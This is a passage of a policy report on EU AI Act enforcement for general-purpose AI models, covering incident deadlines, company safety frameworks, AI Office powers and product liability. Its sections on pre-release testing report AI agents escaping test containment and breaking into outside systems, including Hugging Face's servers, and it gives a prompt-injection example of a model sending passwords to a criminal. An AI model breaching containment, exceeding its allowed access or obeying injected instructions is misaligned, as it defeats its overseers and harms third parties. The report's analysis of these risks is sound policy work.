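Serious incidents have their own deadlines under Measure 9.3. Except in exceptional circumstances, a Signatory must send an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within the following times:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
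| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, or that a link is reasonably likely. If the hospital attack caused irreversible disruption and a patient died, the provider would have to report the disruption within two days and the death within ten.

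The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make providers less reluctant to report early.

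Short deadlines help little if the provider learns of the incident late. Companies that use the model are often the first to notice a problem, so Measure 9.1 requires the provider to tell integrators, modifiers and users about its reporting channels. A provider that publishes its model's weights could put a reporting address on the download page and in the licence. Providers must also look for incidents themselves, for example in police reports, the media and research papers.

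### How published frameworks treat deployment

Companies combine capability thresholds with deployment in different ways. Google, a Signatory, published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. It sets capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

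Tools affect the result of this first test, because Google tries to give the model suitable agent software and computing power. Google considers the scale of the deployment only once the model has reached one of the levels. One factor at that point is that a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a large public one. Waiting until then to consider scale makes sense for a model that can't help with a cyberattack however many people ask it to, but it works less well for manipulation, where many small effects may add up.

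Google decides whether to repeat the full capability assessment based on whether a new version has gained capabilities or performs materially better. Connecting an unchanged model to a powerful new tool wouldn't obviously meet that test, although it could require a new Model Report under Measure 7.6. Google's earlier tests may have covered a similar tool, and its monitoring after release may catch the change. A Signatory would still do better to list new tools as a separate trigger for repeating the assessment.

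Google's framework allows an exception to its recommended level of security for published weights if Google judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. The remaining risk must still be acceptable. But the framework doesn't explain how Google would weigh the benefits, so an outsider can't predict which models would qualify.

Meta has not signed the Code, but its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version appeared in 2026, covers open-weight releases in more detail. It classifies a model's cyber risk separately for each planned form of release. Meta tests the base model if it is meant for internal use, adds tools and agent software if it is meant for an app or API, and also fine-tunes the model if the weights will be open or the API will allow fine-tuning. The same model can therefore be in a lower risk class behind an API than with published weights.

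This largely resolves the tension in Measure 4.1, because Meta still measures capabilities but does so under the conditions each release creates. Meta also assumes that attackers can retrain an open model, and it updates its published risk report when a model moves from closed to open release. The cyber thresholds still do not include user numbers. The framework also leaves harms that build up gradually to other company processes, so it would not cover a slow effect on users' mental health.

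Meta's example of an acceptance standard for biological risk is less convincing. On a test of dangerous biology questions, the model must respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. At exactly 40%, an attacker who made three independent attempts would get at least one unsafe answer with this probability:

1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94%

Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models or riskier deployments. An unsafe answer also may not be enough to build a weapon. But a refusal rate is a poor basis for accepting the risk when an attacker can ask again, and it is even weaker for open-weight models because people can remove their refusals.

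METR's template is stricter about release. It rules out open weights for any model that reaches its tier for chemical and biological weapons. At its cyber tier, it requires monitoring to detect criminals and identity checks for users who want advanced hacking help. It doesn't explicitly forbid open weights at that tier, but a provider could not apply either measure to downloaded copies.

| | Google | Meta | METR's template |
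|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Adds suitable agent software to capability tests | Tests with the tools available for the planned release | Matches expected tool access, and tests again before adding tools |
| Users | Considers scale after the model reaches a capability level | Doesn't include user numbers in the cyber thresholds | Uses user numbers when choosing which further risks to assess |
| Published weights | Weighs benefits against risks | Tests the model after fine-tuning | Rules them out at the chemical and biological tier |

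A Signatory can't defend a weak framework by pointing out that its competitors have weak ones too. In a later version of the template, METR (2025) notes that the Code requires companies to meet and exceed best practice.

Mistral is an example of how little a public document may contain. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, quotes the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, which assigns downstream deployers "primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls" because the model has open weights. This is reasonable in that a hospital knows better than Mistral which checks its staff need. But the statement doesn't show how likely misuse is or what happens if a deployer adds no controls, and a model with systemic risk would need an assessment of both. A model card is not a Model Report, however, and Mistral may have given the AI Office information that it has not published.

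Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Mistral a failing grade and ranked it last, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The grades suggest that a company's signature on the Code is a poor guide to the quality of its safety work, though they are only indirect evidence about deployment because they cover much more than that.

In a weak Model Report, the fictional provider might state that the model is below the critical cyber tier, that the terms of use forbid hacking and that customers are responsible for their own products. All of this could be true, but the AI Office would not learn which tools the provider had tested or how it had estimated the number of attackers. In a stronger report, the provider would give the score of 62 and the expected gains, show how the 9.6% estimate changes with user numbers, and admit that it doesn't know what a fifth of its customers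 do with function calling. The AI Office could then challenge each assumption and ask for the missing evidence.

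## How the AI Office checks providers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the legal power to demand missing evidence from providers. It can also test a model and order the provider to change it or take it off the EU market, and the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

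### From a question to a fine

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act contain the main powers. The examples in the table are invented.

| Power | Condition | Example for the fictional provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | The Office needs them to assess compliance | The Office asks what customers connect to the model through function calling |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Outside experts run the model as a coding agent with a large token budget |
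| Require mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | The provider must add a filter against hacking requests |
| Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The provider must stop offering the model in the EU |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | The provider pays for having ignored a known risk |

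Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a provider doesn't answer the Commission's first request for information, the Commission can send a second, after which the provider risks a fine for not responding. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, so a provider should admit what it doesn't know rather than guess.

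The Act lets the Commission request access for an evaluation through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in April that draft implementing rules went further, listing model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The institute welcomed this because tests through an API can miss some systemic risks. The OpenAI incident supports this point. The flaw that let the agents onto the internet was in a package store, which an evaluator sending questions through an API would not have seen.

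The Office also needs people who can use this access. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Fortune (2026) reported in July that another 38 people would join to monitor AI companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. In a separate announcement, the European Commission (2026) said it expected a new EU evaluation capacity, which will cover cybersecurity, to be running in 2027.

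Critics doubt that the Office can yet verify what providers tell it. Three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and evaluation results. This is a fair criticism of the Code too, because a provider chooses the test setups that its Model Report describes.

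The largest possible fine follows a simple rule:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If the fictional provider had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million. A small developer with a turnover of €20 million could in theory have to pay three quarters of that turnover. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

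### Complaints from integrators

Article 89 gives integrators the right to complain to the AI Office about a model's provider. A complaint has to name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts, and explain which rules the integrator thinks the provider has broken and the reasons for thinking so. Integrators can include evidence they have gathered themselves.

Suppose the travel app's owner asks the fictional provider how reliably its model follows spending limits, and the provider refuses to answer. The Act requires providers to give integrators documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations, so the owner could complain to the AI Office that the provider has withheld this information. The owner's logs of bookings that went wrong would be useful evidence.

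Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a reporting channel for downstream providers and a whistleblower tool. These channels can give the Office information that a model provider doesn't have or would rather not share. They won't necessarily lead to an investigation, because the Act gives downstream providers a right to complain but sets no deadline for the Office to act. A downstream provider may also hesitate to report a company whose API it depends on.

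A company that builds a product on downloaded weights is also an integrator and has the same right to complain. It may know more than the developer about how the model behaves in use, and it risks less by complaining because the developer can't close its account.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

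The questions varied by company. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Euractiv's figure of more than 30 refers to questions about copyright.

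In August, Virkkunen didn't say which companies had received requests. In October she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies had received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It would be useful to know whether the Chinese companies include developers of open-weight models, who would have much less to report about how people use their models.

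Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes a speech of 14 October in Dublin in which Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. In remarks to the Scientific Panel five days earlier, she had said that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euractiv's interview adds some detail:

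| Topic | What the Commission wants to know | Related source of risk in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and how they protect their physical infrastructure | Theft, poor infrastructure security and access to tools |
| External evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with outside safety recommendations | None directly, but evaluators can test all of them |
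| Monitoring of use | How developers track a model's use once it is available to the public | Possibly user numbers, human oversight and unsuitable uses |

The last entry is uncertain because the questions and answers aren't public. Outsiders can't tell whether the Office asked how many people use integrators' products, which tools customers connect, or how a developer decided to publish its weights. A provider preparing for a request should have answers to these questions anyway, since the Code requires it to consider all of them.

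OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the break-ins during their tests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether these cases affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. Uuk adds that the Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

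The Office asked about "all instances", so it may learn of incidents that the companies haven't published. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, says the Office found those documents insufficient.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The break-ins happened during testing, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion's scope was unclear long before the break-ins. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*, listed the Act's application during development among the issues companies and lawyers were trying to resolve in April 2025.

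Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

An unnamed Commission official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

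This comparison is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but it doesn't answer Scannell's objection. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which describes a planned trial better than an accident.

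The Commission has a stronger argument about models already on the market, because the exclusion covers only the period before a model is placed on the market. Anthropic gave vetted partners access to Claude Mythos 5 in June. If some of those partners were in the EU, that access would have placed the model on the EU market, and later tests of it would fall outside the exclusion.

The Code of Practice covers the whole model lifecycle. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have to assess systemic risk during development, and Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks that stem from development. A provider that releases a model therefore can't leave its development out of the assessment.

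The Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act to activities that the law excludes. It helps least with a model that never reaches the market, such as the research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission could argue that OpenAI had placed that model on the market by using it in internal processes essential to its products, but it would need evidence of that use. The Act also has an exception for scientific research, which *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes from the one for product-oriented research.

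The Commission would therefore do better to focus on the companies' risk assessments than to treat an escape as a release. It may be planning to. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion would still be an obstacle if the assessment concerned only an unreleased model.

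By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company or found that either had broken the law. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The outcome will matter to other developers too. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

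### What the powers can achieve after release

The Office has the same powers over every model with systemic risk, but their effect depends on how the provider distributes it.

| Power | Closed model hosted by its provider | Model resold through cloud platforms | Weights people have already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Can reveal tests, traffic and tool use | Can reveal tests and whatever the platforms share with the provider | Can reveal tests, but little about use |
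| Evaluation | Needs access from the provider | Needs access from the provider, and may miss differences between platforms | Needs no permission to test the published version |
| Mitigation | Can protect every user of the service | Can protect users once each platform has made the change | Protects only people who install a new version |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Can end access within hours | Can end access one platform at a time | Can stop the provider's own downloads, but can't retrieve copies |
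| Fine | Can punish a breach and deter others | Can punish a breach and deter others | Can punish a breach and deter others, but leaves the copies in use |

The Office can enforce restrictions most effectively against a closed model. An EU order could take effect as quickly as the US order on Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic disabled the model the same day. A provider can also identify customers in the EU more easily than it can check their nationality, though some users would still get around the restriction by hiding their location.

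The Office may have trouble getting information about a resold model. Articles 91 to 93 apply to the model's provider, so the Office can't use them to demand logs from a platform that only resells the model. If the fictional provider's contract with the platform gave it no usage data, it could truthfully tell the Office that it had none. The Office could then ask how the provider does the post-release monitoring that the Code requires, and the provider might have to renegotiate the contract.

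Responsibility is also divided when an integrator causes the problem. The Office can ask the fictional provider to stop its model from making unconfirmed payments, but it can't use Article 93 against the travel app's owner. The European Commission says that the Office supervises systems from the model's own provider under the Act's transparency rules and bans on harmful practices, while national authorities supervise most others. The provider's chat app and the travel app can therefore have different supervisors even though they use the same model.

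Open-weight models are the easiest for the AI Office to test because it can download them, remove their refusals and train them further without the provider's cooperation. But if the tests reveal a serious danger, an order to withdraw or recall the model won't remove the copies people already have.

A fine is still a useful deterrent because it doesn't depend on control over the copies. A provider that expects to pay €60 million for a careless release has a reason to test more thoroughly first. The threat is weaker against a developer with no offices or paying customers in the EU, because the Commission may struggle to collect the fine.

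To prevent harm from open weights, the AI Office has to act before the provider publishes them. The Act doesn't require a licence or advance approval, and the Office may not receive the Model Report until the day of release or later. It can still restrict a hosted model after reading a late report, but by then people may have downloaded an open model thousands of times.

The Office may know about a model before it is on the market, because a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training compute will cross the threshold. The Office could then ask whether the provider plans to publish the weights. But if the exclusion for development means the Office can't compel an answer until the model is on the market, a provider that publishes the weights on the first day could avoid scrutiny until it is too late to withdraw them.

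The fictional provider can't avoid scrutiny in this way, because its model is already on the market through its app and API. The Office can ask about the planned release now, test the model without its safeguards and, if necessary, require the provider to keep the weights private.

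## How far a provider is answerable for what others do with its model

The AI Office can act against a model's provider even when an integrator or a user caused the problem. A provider may have to assess a condition that creates risk, reduce that risk or pay for the resulting harm, and it can have one of these duties without the others.

A provider assessing the risk of cyberattacks has to consider targets such as hospitals with outdated computers, because the Code lists a vulnerable environment as a source of risk. The provider doesn't have to replace the computers, but it may have to restrict its model if criminals could use the model to attack them. If an attack injures a patient, liability law determines who pays, and the Code doesn't change that law.

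### What the provider has to assess and reduce

The Safety and Security Chapter limits its main duties to systemic risks "stemming from the model", a phrase it doesn't define. On a narrow reading, the phrase would cover only what the model does by itself, and a provider could blame everything else on careless integrators. That reading is hard to defend because the glossary defines the use of a model as use by the Signatory "or other actors".

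A sensible test is whether the model makes a material difference to the risk. Suppose a travel app keeps its customers' passwords in an unprotected file. A thief can copy the file without using AI, so the risk doesn't come from the model. But if the app lets the model read the file, and a hidden instruction on a website gets the model to send the passwords to a criminal, the model's behaviour is part of the cause.

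The Code also limits the assessment of surrounding software to what is reasonably foreseeable. This standard is objective, so it covers what a careful provider could foresee, even if the actual provider did not. It is easier to apply to types of use than to individual cases. The fictional provider, for example, can foresee that some customer will connect its model to industrial equipment, but not which customer or when.

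Parts of the rules on test setups and on documenting integrations depend on what the provider actually knows. Limiting the rules this way is reasonable where the facts concern another company's product, which the provider may have no right to inspect.

A provider must reduce risk until it is acceptable, which needn't mean zero. Besides changing its model, it can adjust its licence or offer tools that help others reduce the risk. The fictional provider could, for instance, give integrators a ready-made confirmation step for payments, but the Code gives it no power to make the travel app use that step. If too many integrators ignore the step and the risk becomes unacceptable, the provider has to restrict its own model.

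### Whether it pays not to look

Read literally, the knowledge limits leave a provider better off if it doesn't ask how its customers use its model. Suppose two providers each have 12,000 business customers, 30 of which have connected the model to industrial equipment. One surveys its customers and finds 25 of these connections. It now has to describe them to the AI Office on request, and it may have to run new tests and update its Model Report. The other doesn't survey its customers and avoids this work.

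As part of its monitoring duties, a Signatory must consider collecting information about breaches of its use restrictions and the incidents that follow. A recital adds that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time the provider learns of it, so the provider needs a system for tracking such information before an incident occurs.

Under another recital, Signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A provider that has arranged not to know what its customers do with its model would struggle to defend that arrangement as a good-faith interpretation of the measures.

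These duties still leave gaps. Signatories can choose their monitoring methods, and nothing expressly requires them to ask customers what they have built. A provider may have a legitimate reason to keep few logs, since many businesses don't want a supplier to read their data. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a provider keeps few logs for that reason or to avoid learning how its model is used.

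The gaps matter little for a well-known use like industrial control, but more for unusual uses and for facts that only a customer can supply, such as whether an operator can override the model. The AI Office could close most of them by applying the legal concept of constructive knowledge, which treats a provider as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The Code doesn't mention this concept, but the recital on interpretation allows for it.

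### What integrators and deployers have to do

Most of the AI Act's duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or that serve as safety components in the water supply. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life and make it accurate, robust and secure. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

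The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the 2026 amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many products will never be classed as high-risk. An app that books holidays probably won't be, so its owner will have few duties under the Act beyond telling travellers that they are dealing with an AI.

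A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider then has to cooperate with that company, including by sharing documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and how it fails, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The rule concerns AI systems, so it would fit the fictional provider's chat app better than the bare model behind its API.

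Article 53(1)(b) requires a model's provider to give those who integrate the bare model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the tasks the model suits, the acceptable use policy, the technical requirements for integration and information about the training data. Gil Gasiola (2025) explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that providers must offer this information proactively, whereas authorities have to request the information meant for them. The Code's Transparency Chapter includes a form that shows which items are for which recipients.

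The annex doesn't list safety test results, which belong in the documentation for the AI Office, and an integrator has no general right to see the Model Report. The travel app's owner could therefore learn that the model accepts images and supports function calling, but not how often it followed hidden instructions in the provider's tests. A provider that wants integrators to reduce risk should share such results with them anyway, leaving out details that would help attackers.

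### What contracts and use policies can shift

Contracts can divide work and costs between companies. The fictional provider could require its customers to keep a human check on payments, report incidents within two days, accept audits and reimburse it for claims that result from a breach. Measure 4.2 of the Code mentions changes to licences and usage restrictions as ways to restrict a model, so a use policy can be part of how the provider itself reduces risk.

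A provider can't transfer its duties under Article 55 to a customer by contract, and a foreseeable use remains foreseeable even if the contract forbids it. If the fictional provider forbids customers to connect its model to power stations, the ban shows that the provider had thought of this use. An unenforced ban could count as evidence against the provider.

The European Commission takes a similar view of disclaimers in its draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a provider of a general-purpose AI system has to exclude high-risk uses explicitly in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

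A customer's promise to reimburse the provider protects the provider only if the customer can pay. If a court orders the provider to pay €2 million and the integrator responsible has only €500,000, the provider bears the other €1.5 million (invented figures). The provider should therefore consider its customers' insurance as well as their promises.

### When a provider has to pay for damage

The main EU law on compensation is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

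The directive counts software as a product. Under its recitals, this applies whether the software runs on a phone or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The recitals don't mention AI models separately, but a "component" can be any intangible item that a company integrates into a product or connects to it. That probably includes a model that an app calls through an API.

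Published weights are a less certain case. The recitals exclude information and "mere source code", and a provider could argue that a file of numbers is more like these than like a working program. A victim could reply that the numbers determine what the finished product does. A similar dispute could arise if a chatbot gives a wrong answer, which a defendant might call information rather than a malfunction.

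The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

| Victims can claim for | The directive alone gives no claim for |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property, unless its use is exclusively professional | Damage to a company's machines |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Loss of data used for work |
| Resulting costs, such as treatment and lost income | Discrimination or a breach of privacy |

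If the travel app books the wrong flight, the directive does not cover the money the traveller loses, and the traveller would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The directive also does not cover most of the broader harms in a systemic risk assessment, such as damage to elections.

#### How the law divides liability between companies

Suppose, as an invented example, that a manufacturer uses another company's model to build an app that reads prescriptions and reminds patients to take their medicine. The model misreads a dose, and a patient suffers an injury that a court values at €300,000. The patient can claim the full amount from the app's manufacturer, or from the model's provider if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the companies divide the cost between themselves.

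The provider can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the app's design, for example because the app shrank each photograph until nobody could read the dose. But if the model was defective, the provider can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the app's maker should have noticed the mistake. A contract between the two companies can't limit the patient's claim either.

Warnings aren't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, according to a recital in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024). The safety people can expect also depends on reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a tired user's lapse of concentration. Under another recital, a manufacturer is liable for harm from unexpected behaviour if it designed the product to be able to develop such behaviour.

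#### What counts as control

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else.

The fictional provider can clearly supply updates while it hosts the model. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in March and the provider left it unrepaired until June, it could not escape liability for an injury in May just because the flaw was unknown at release. The definition of control mentions only the ability to supply updates, so even downloaded copies might legally remain within the provider's control after it had lost control of them in practice. Courts will have to decide whether the definition covers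 such copies.

Control also includes consenting to other companies' components. The directive is more favourable to the provider here, because making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. Supporting function calling would therefore not make the fictional provider responsible for every tool a customer connects.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. Unlike the European Commission's test for modifiers under the AI Act, this test doesn't depend on compute, so a fine-tune that removes refusals could qualify even if it used very little.

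The Code requires providers to foresee that people will remove safeguards, so a modifier might argue that the original risk assessment foresaw its change and that the change is therefore not substantial. A court may reject this argument, because the corresponding recital omits the condition about the original risk assessment and includes any modification that changes a product's risk profile. A company that sells the altered model under its own name counts as a manufacturer for that reason alone.

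#### Free software and published weights

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading it to an open repository isn't commercial in itself. A university that publishes a small research model would normally be exempt. If a company builds that model into a product, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects.

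The fictional provider would have trouble using this exemption. It sells access to the same model, and giving the weights away doesn't make the release non-commercial, because the directive covers commercial supply "free of charge". Its licence might also disqualify it. The recitals describe free software as software that anyone may run, change and redistribute, and a licence that forbids certain uses may not meet that description.

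#### Proving a claim

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The Council of the European Union text gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

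A Signatory has to keep its main safety documentation for at least ten years after release, and the right to compensation also normally lasts ten years. Test results that a provider collected for the AI Office could therefore be used in court. A provider that never ran the tests would have less to disclose, which gives providers another incentive not to test. But under no-fault liability, being unaware of a defect excuses a manufacturer only if scientific and technical knowledge in general, not just its own, was too limited to reveal it.

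It isn't clear whether a breach of Article 55 would by itself help a patient who sues the provider over a wrong dose. A court must presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the harm that occurred. But the rules on systemic risk concern large-scale harm, so the provider could argue that they weren't written to prevent a single wrong dose.

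#### Where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. The fictional model was already on the market, so the directive won't automatically cover it. But under the recitals, a substantial modification through an update counts as a new release, so a major update in January 2027 could bring the model under the directive.

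Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and a victim generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

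Germany's parliament has since passed the law, according to an October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). For a while, a patient in Munich may therefore have a stronger claim than one in Vienna with the same injury.

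The EU has no matching law for claims based on fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that negligence involving an AI system had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Someone who suffers discrimination or financial loss must therefore rely on national law or on other EU rules, such as those on data protection.

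### Three views of who should be responsible

#### The provider knows most and can act for everyone

The practical case for putting duties on the provider is that it can do some work once that thousands of customers would otherwise repeat. If each of the fictional provider's 12,000 business customers spent 100 hours building a filter, the total would be 1.2 million hours. Gardhouse and colleagues make this argument about preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data or producing prohibited content. They expect measures in the model to work more reliably than separate safeguards in every product.

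The provider also has information that others need, since only it knows in detail how it trained the model and which tests the model failed. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) attributes a "particular role and responsibility" to model providers because integrators need a significant understanding of the models they build on.

This is a strong argument for duties concerning the model itself. It is weaker for risks that depend on a particular product, because an expert on language models may know very little about, for example, water pumps. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that a provider can't fully anticipate these risks.

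#### Harm depends on context

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), the model-sharing company's comments on the first draft of the Code, argues that the draft neglected the most likely source of systemic harm. The company saw the main danger as unintentional harm at an unprecedented scale from commercial products that are immature or unsuitable for their task. For example, faulty AI-generated code could cause a global outage like the one that followed CrowdStrike's failed software update.

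The same ability can have different consequences in different products. A model that summarises someone's personal history may help a caseworker, but a person could lose unemployment benefits if an office relied on the summary without checking it. Hugging Face thought large-scale persuasion depended too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce it meaningfully in the model alone. It wanted developers to share information, support independent research and give integrators enough access to test models in their own products.

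Hugging Face has a stake in this question because it hosts other companies' models and speaks for many small developers. Still, its criticism was largely right, since the draft paid too little attention to deployment. The final Code addresses much of that criticism with a list of deployment-related sources of risk and rules on realistic test setups, while keeping the provider's duties.

Later events have weakened some of the criticism. Hugging Face called loss of control "speculative" in December 2024, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The incident doesn't prove that humans will lose control of AI on a large scale, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss. It also supports the point about context, because the agents could not have got out without a badly isolated package store.

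The argument from context is weakest for weapons. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a capable model that answers, not a special product. If that person runs a downloaded copy at home, there is no integrator to regulate, and the Act's duties for deployers don't cover private use.

#### Responsibility should follow control

Under this view, the provider answers for the model, the integrator for the product, and the deployer for how its staff use the product. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some software companies in the United States shifted risk management onto end-users. They warn that this can undermine safety when the people responsible lack practical control.

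Holding each company responsible for what it controls is fair, and it gives each one a reason to fix what it can. But a company can give control away. If its responsibility ended at that point, a provider could reduce its obligations by publishing its model's weights, which is also the decision that makes misuse hardest to stop. A provider should therefore be responsible for the foreseeable results of its own decisions, even if it can't influence what happens afterwards.

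Divided control also causes the "problem of many hands". Suppose the fictional model occasionally obeys instructions hidden in web pages, the travel app passes it pages without checking them, and a business customer has switched off approval for payments. Each company controls one weakness, and the theft requires all three. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties to disclose information don't adequately solve this problem. Somebody also has to test the combined system, and the integrator is usually best placed to do this, provided the model's provider gives it enough information.

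### Four cases

The table judges the provider's position in four invented cases.

| Case | Model's contribution to the harm | Foreseeability | Provider's knowledge | Provider's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An integrator lets the model run a waterworks | Large if the model errs, small if a missing safety check is the main cause | High for the type of use, low for the particular site | Low unless the customer reports it | Partial |
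| A reseller drops a filter | Large if the filter was blocking dangerous answers | High | Depends on tests and audits | Strong while the contract lasts |
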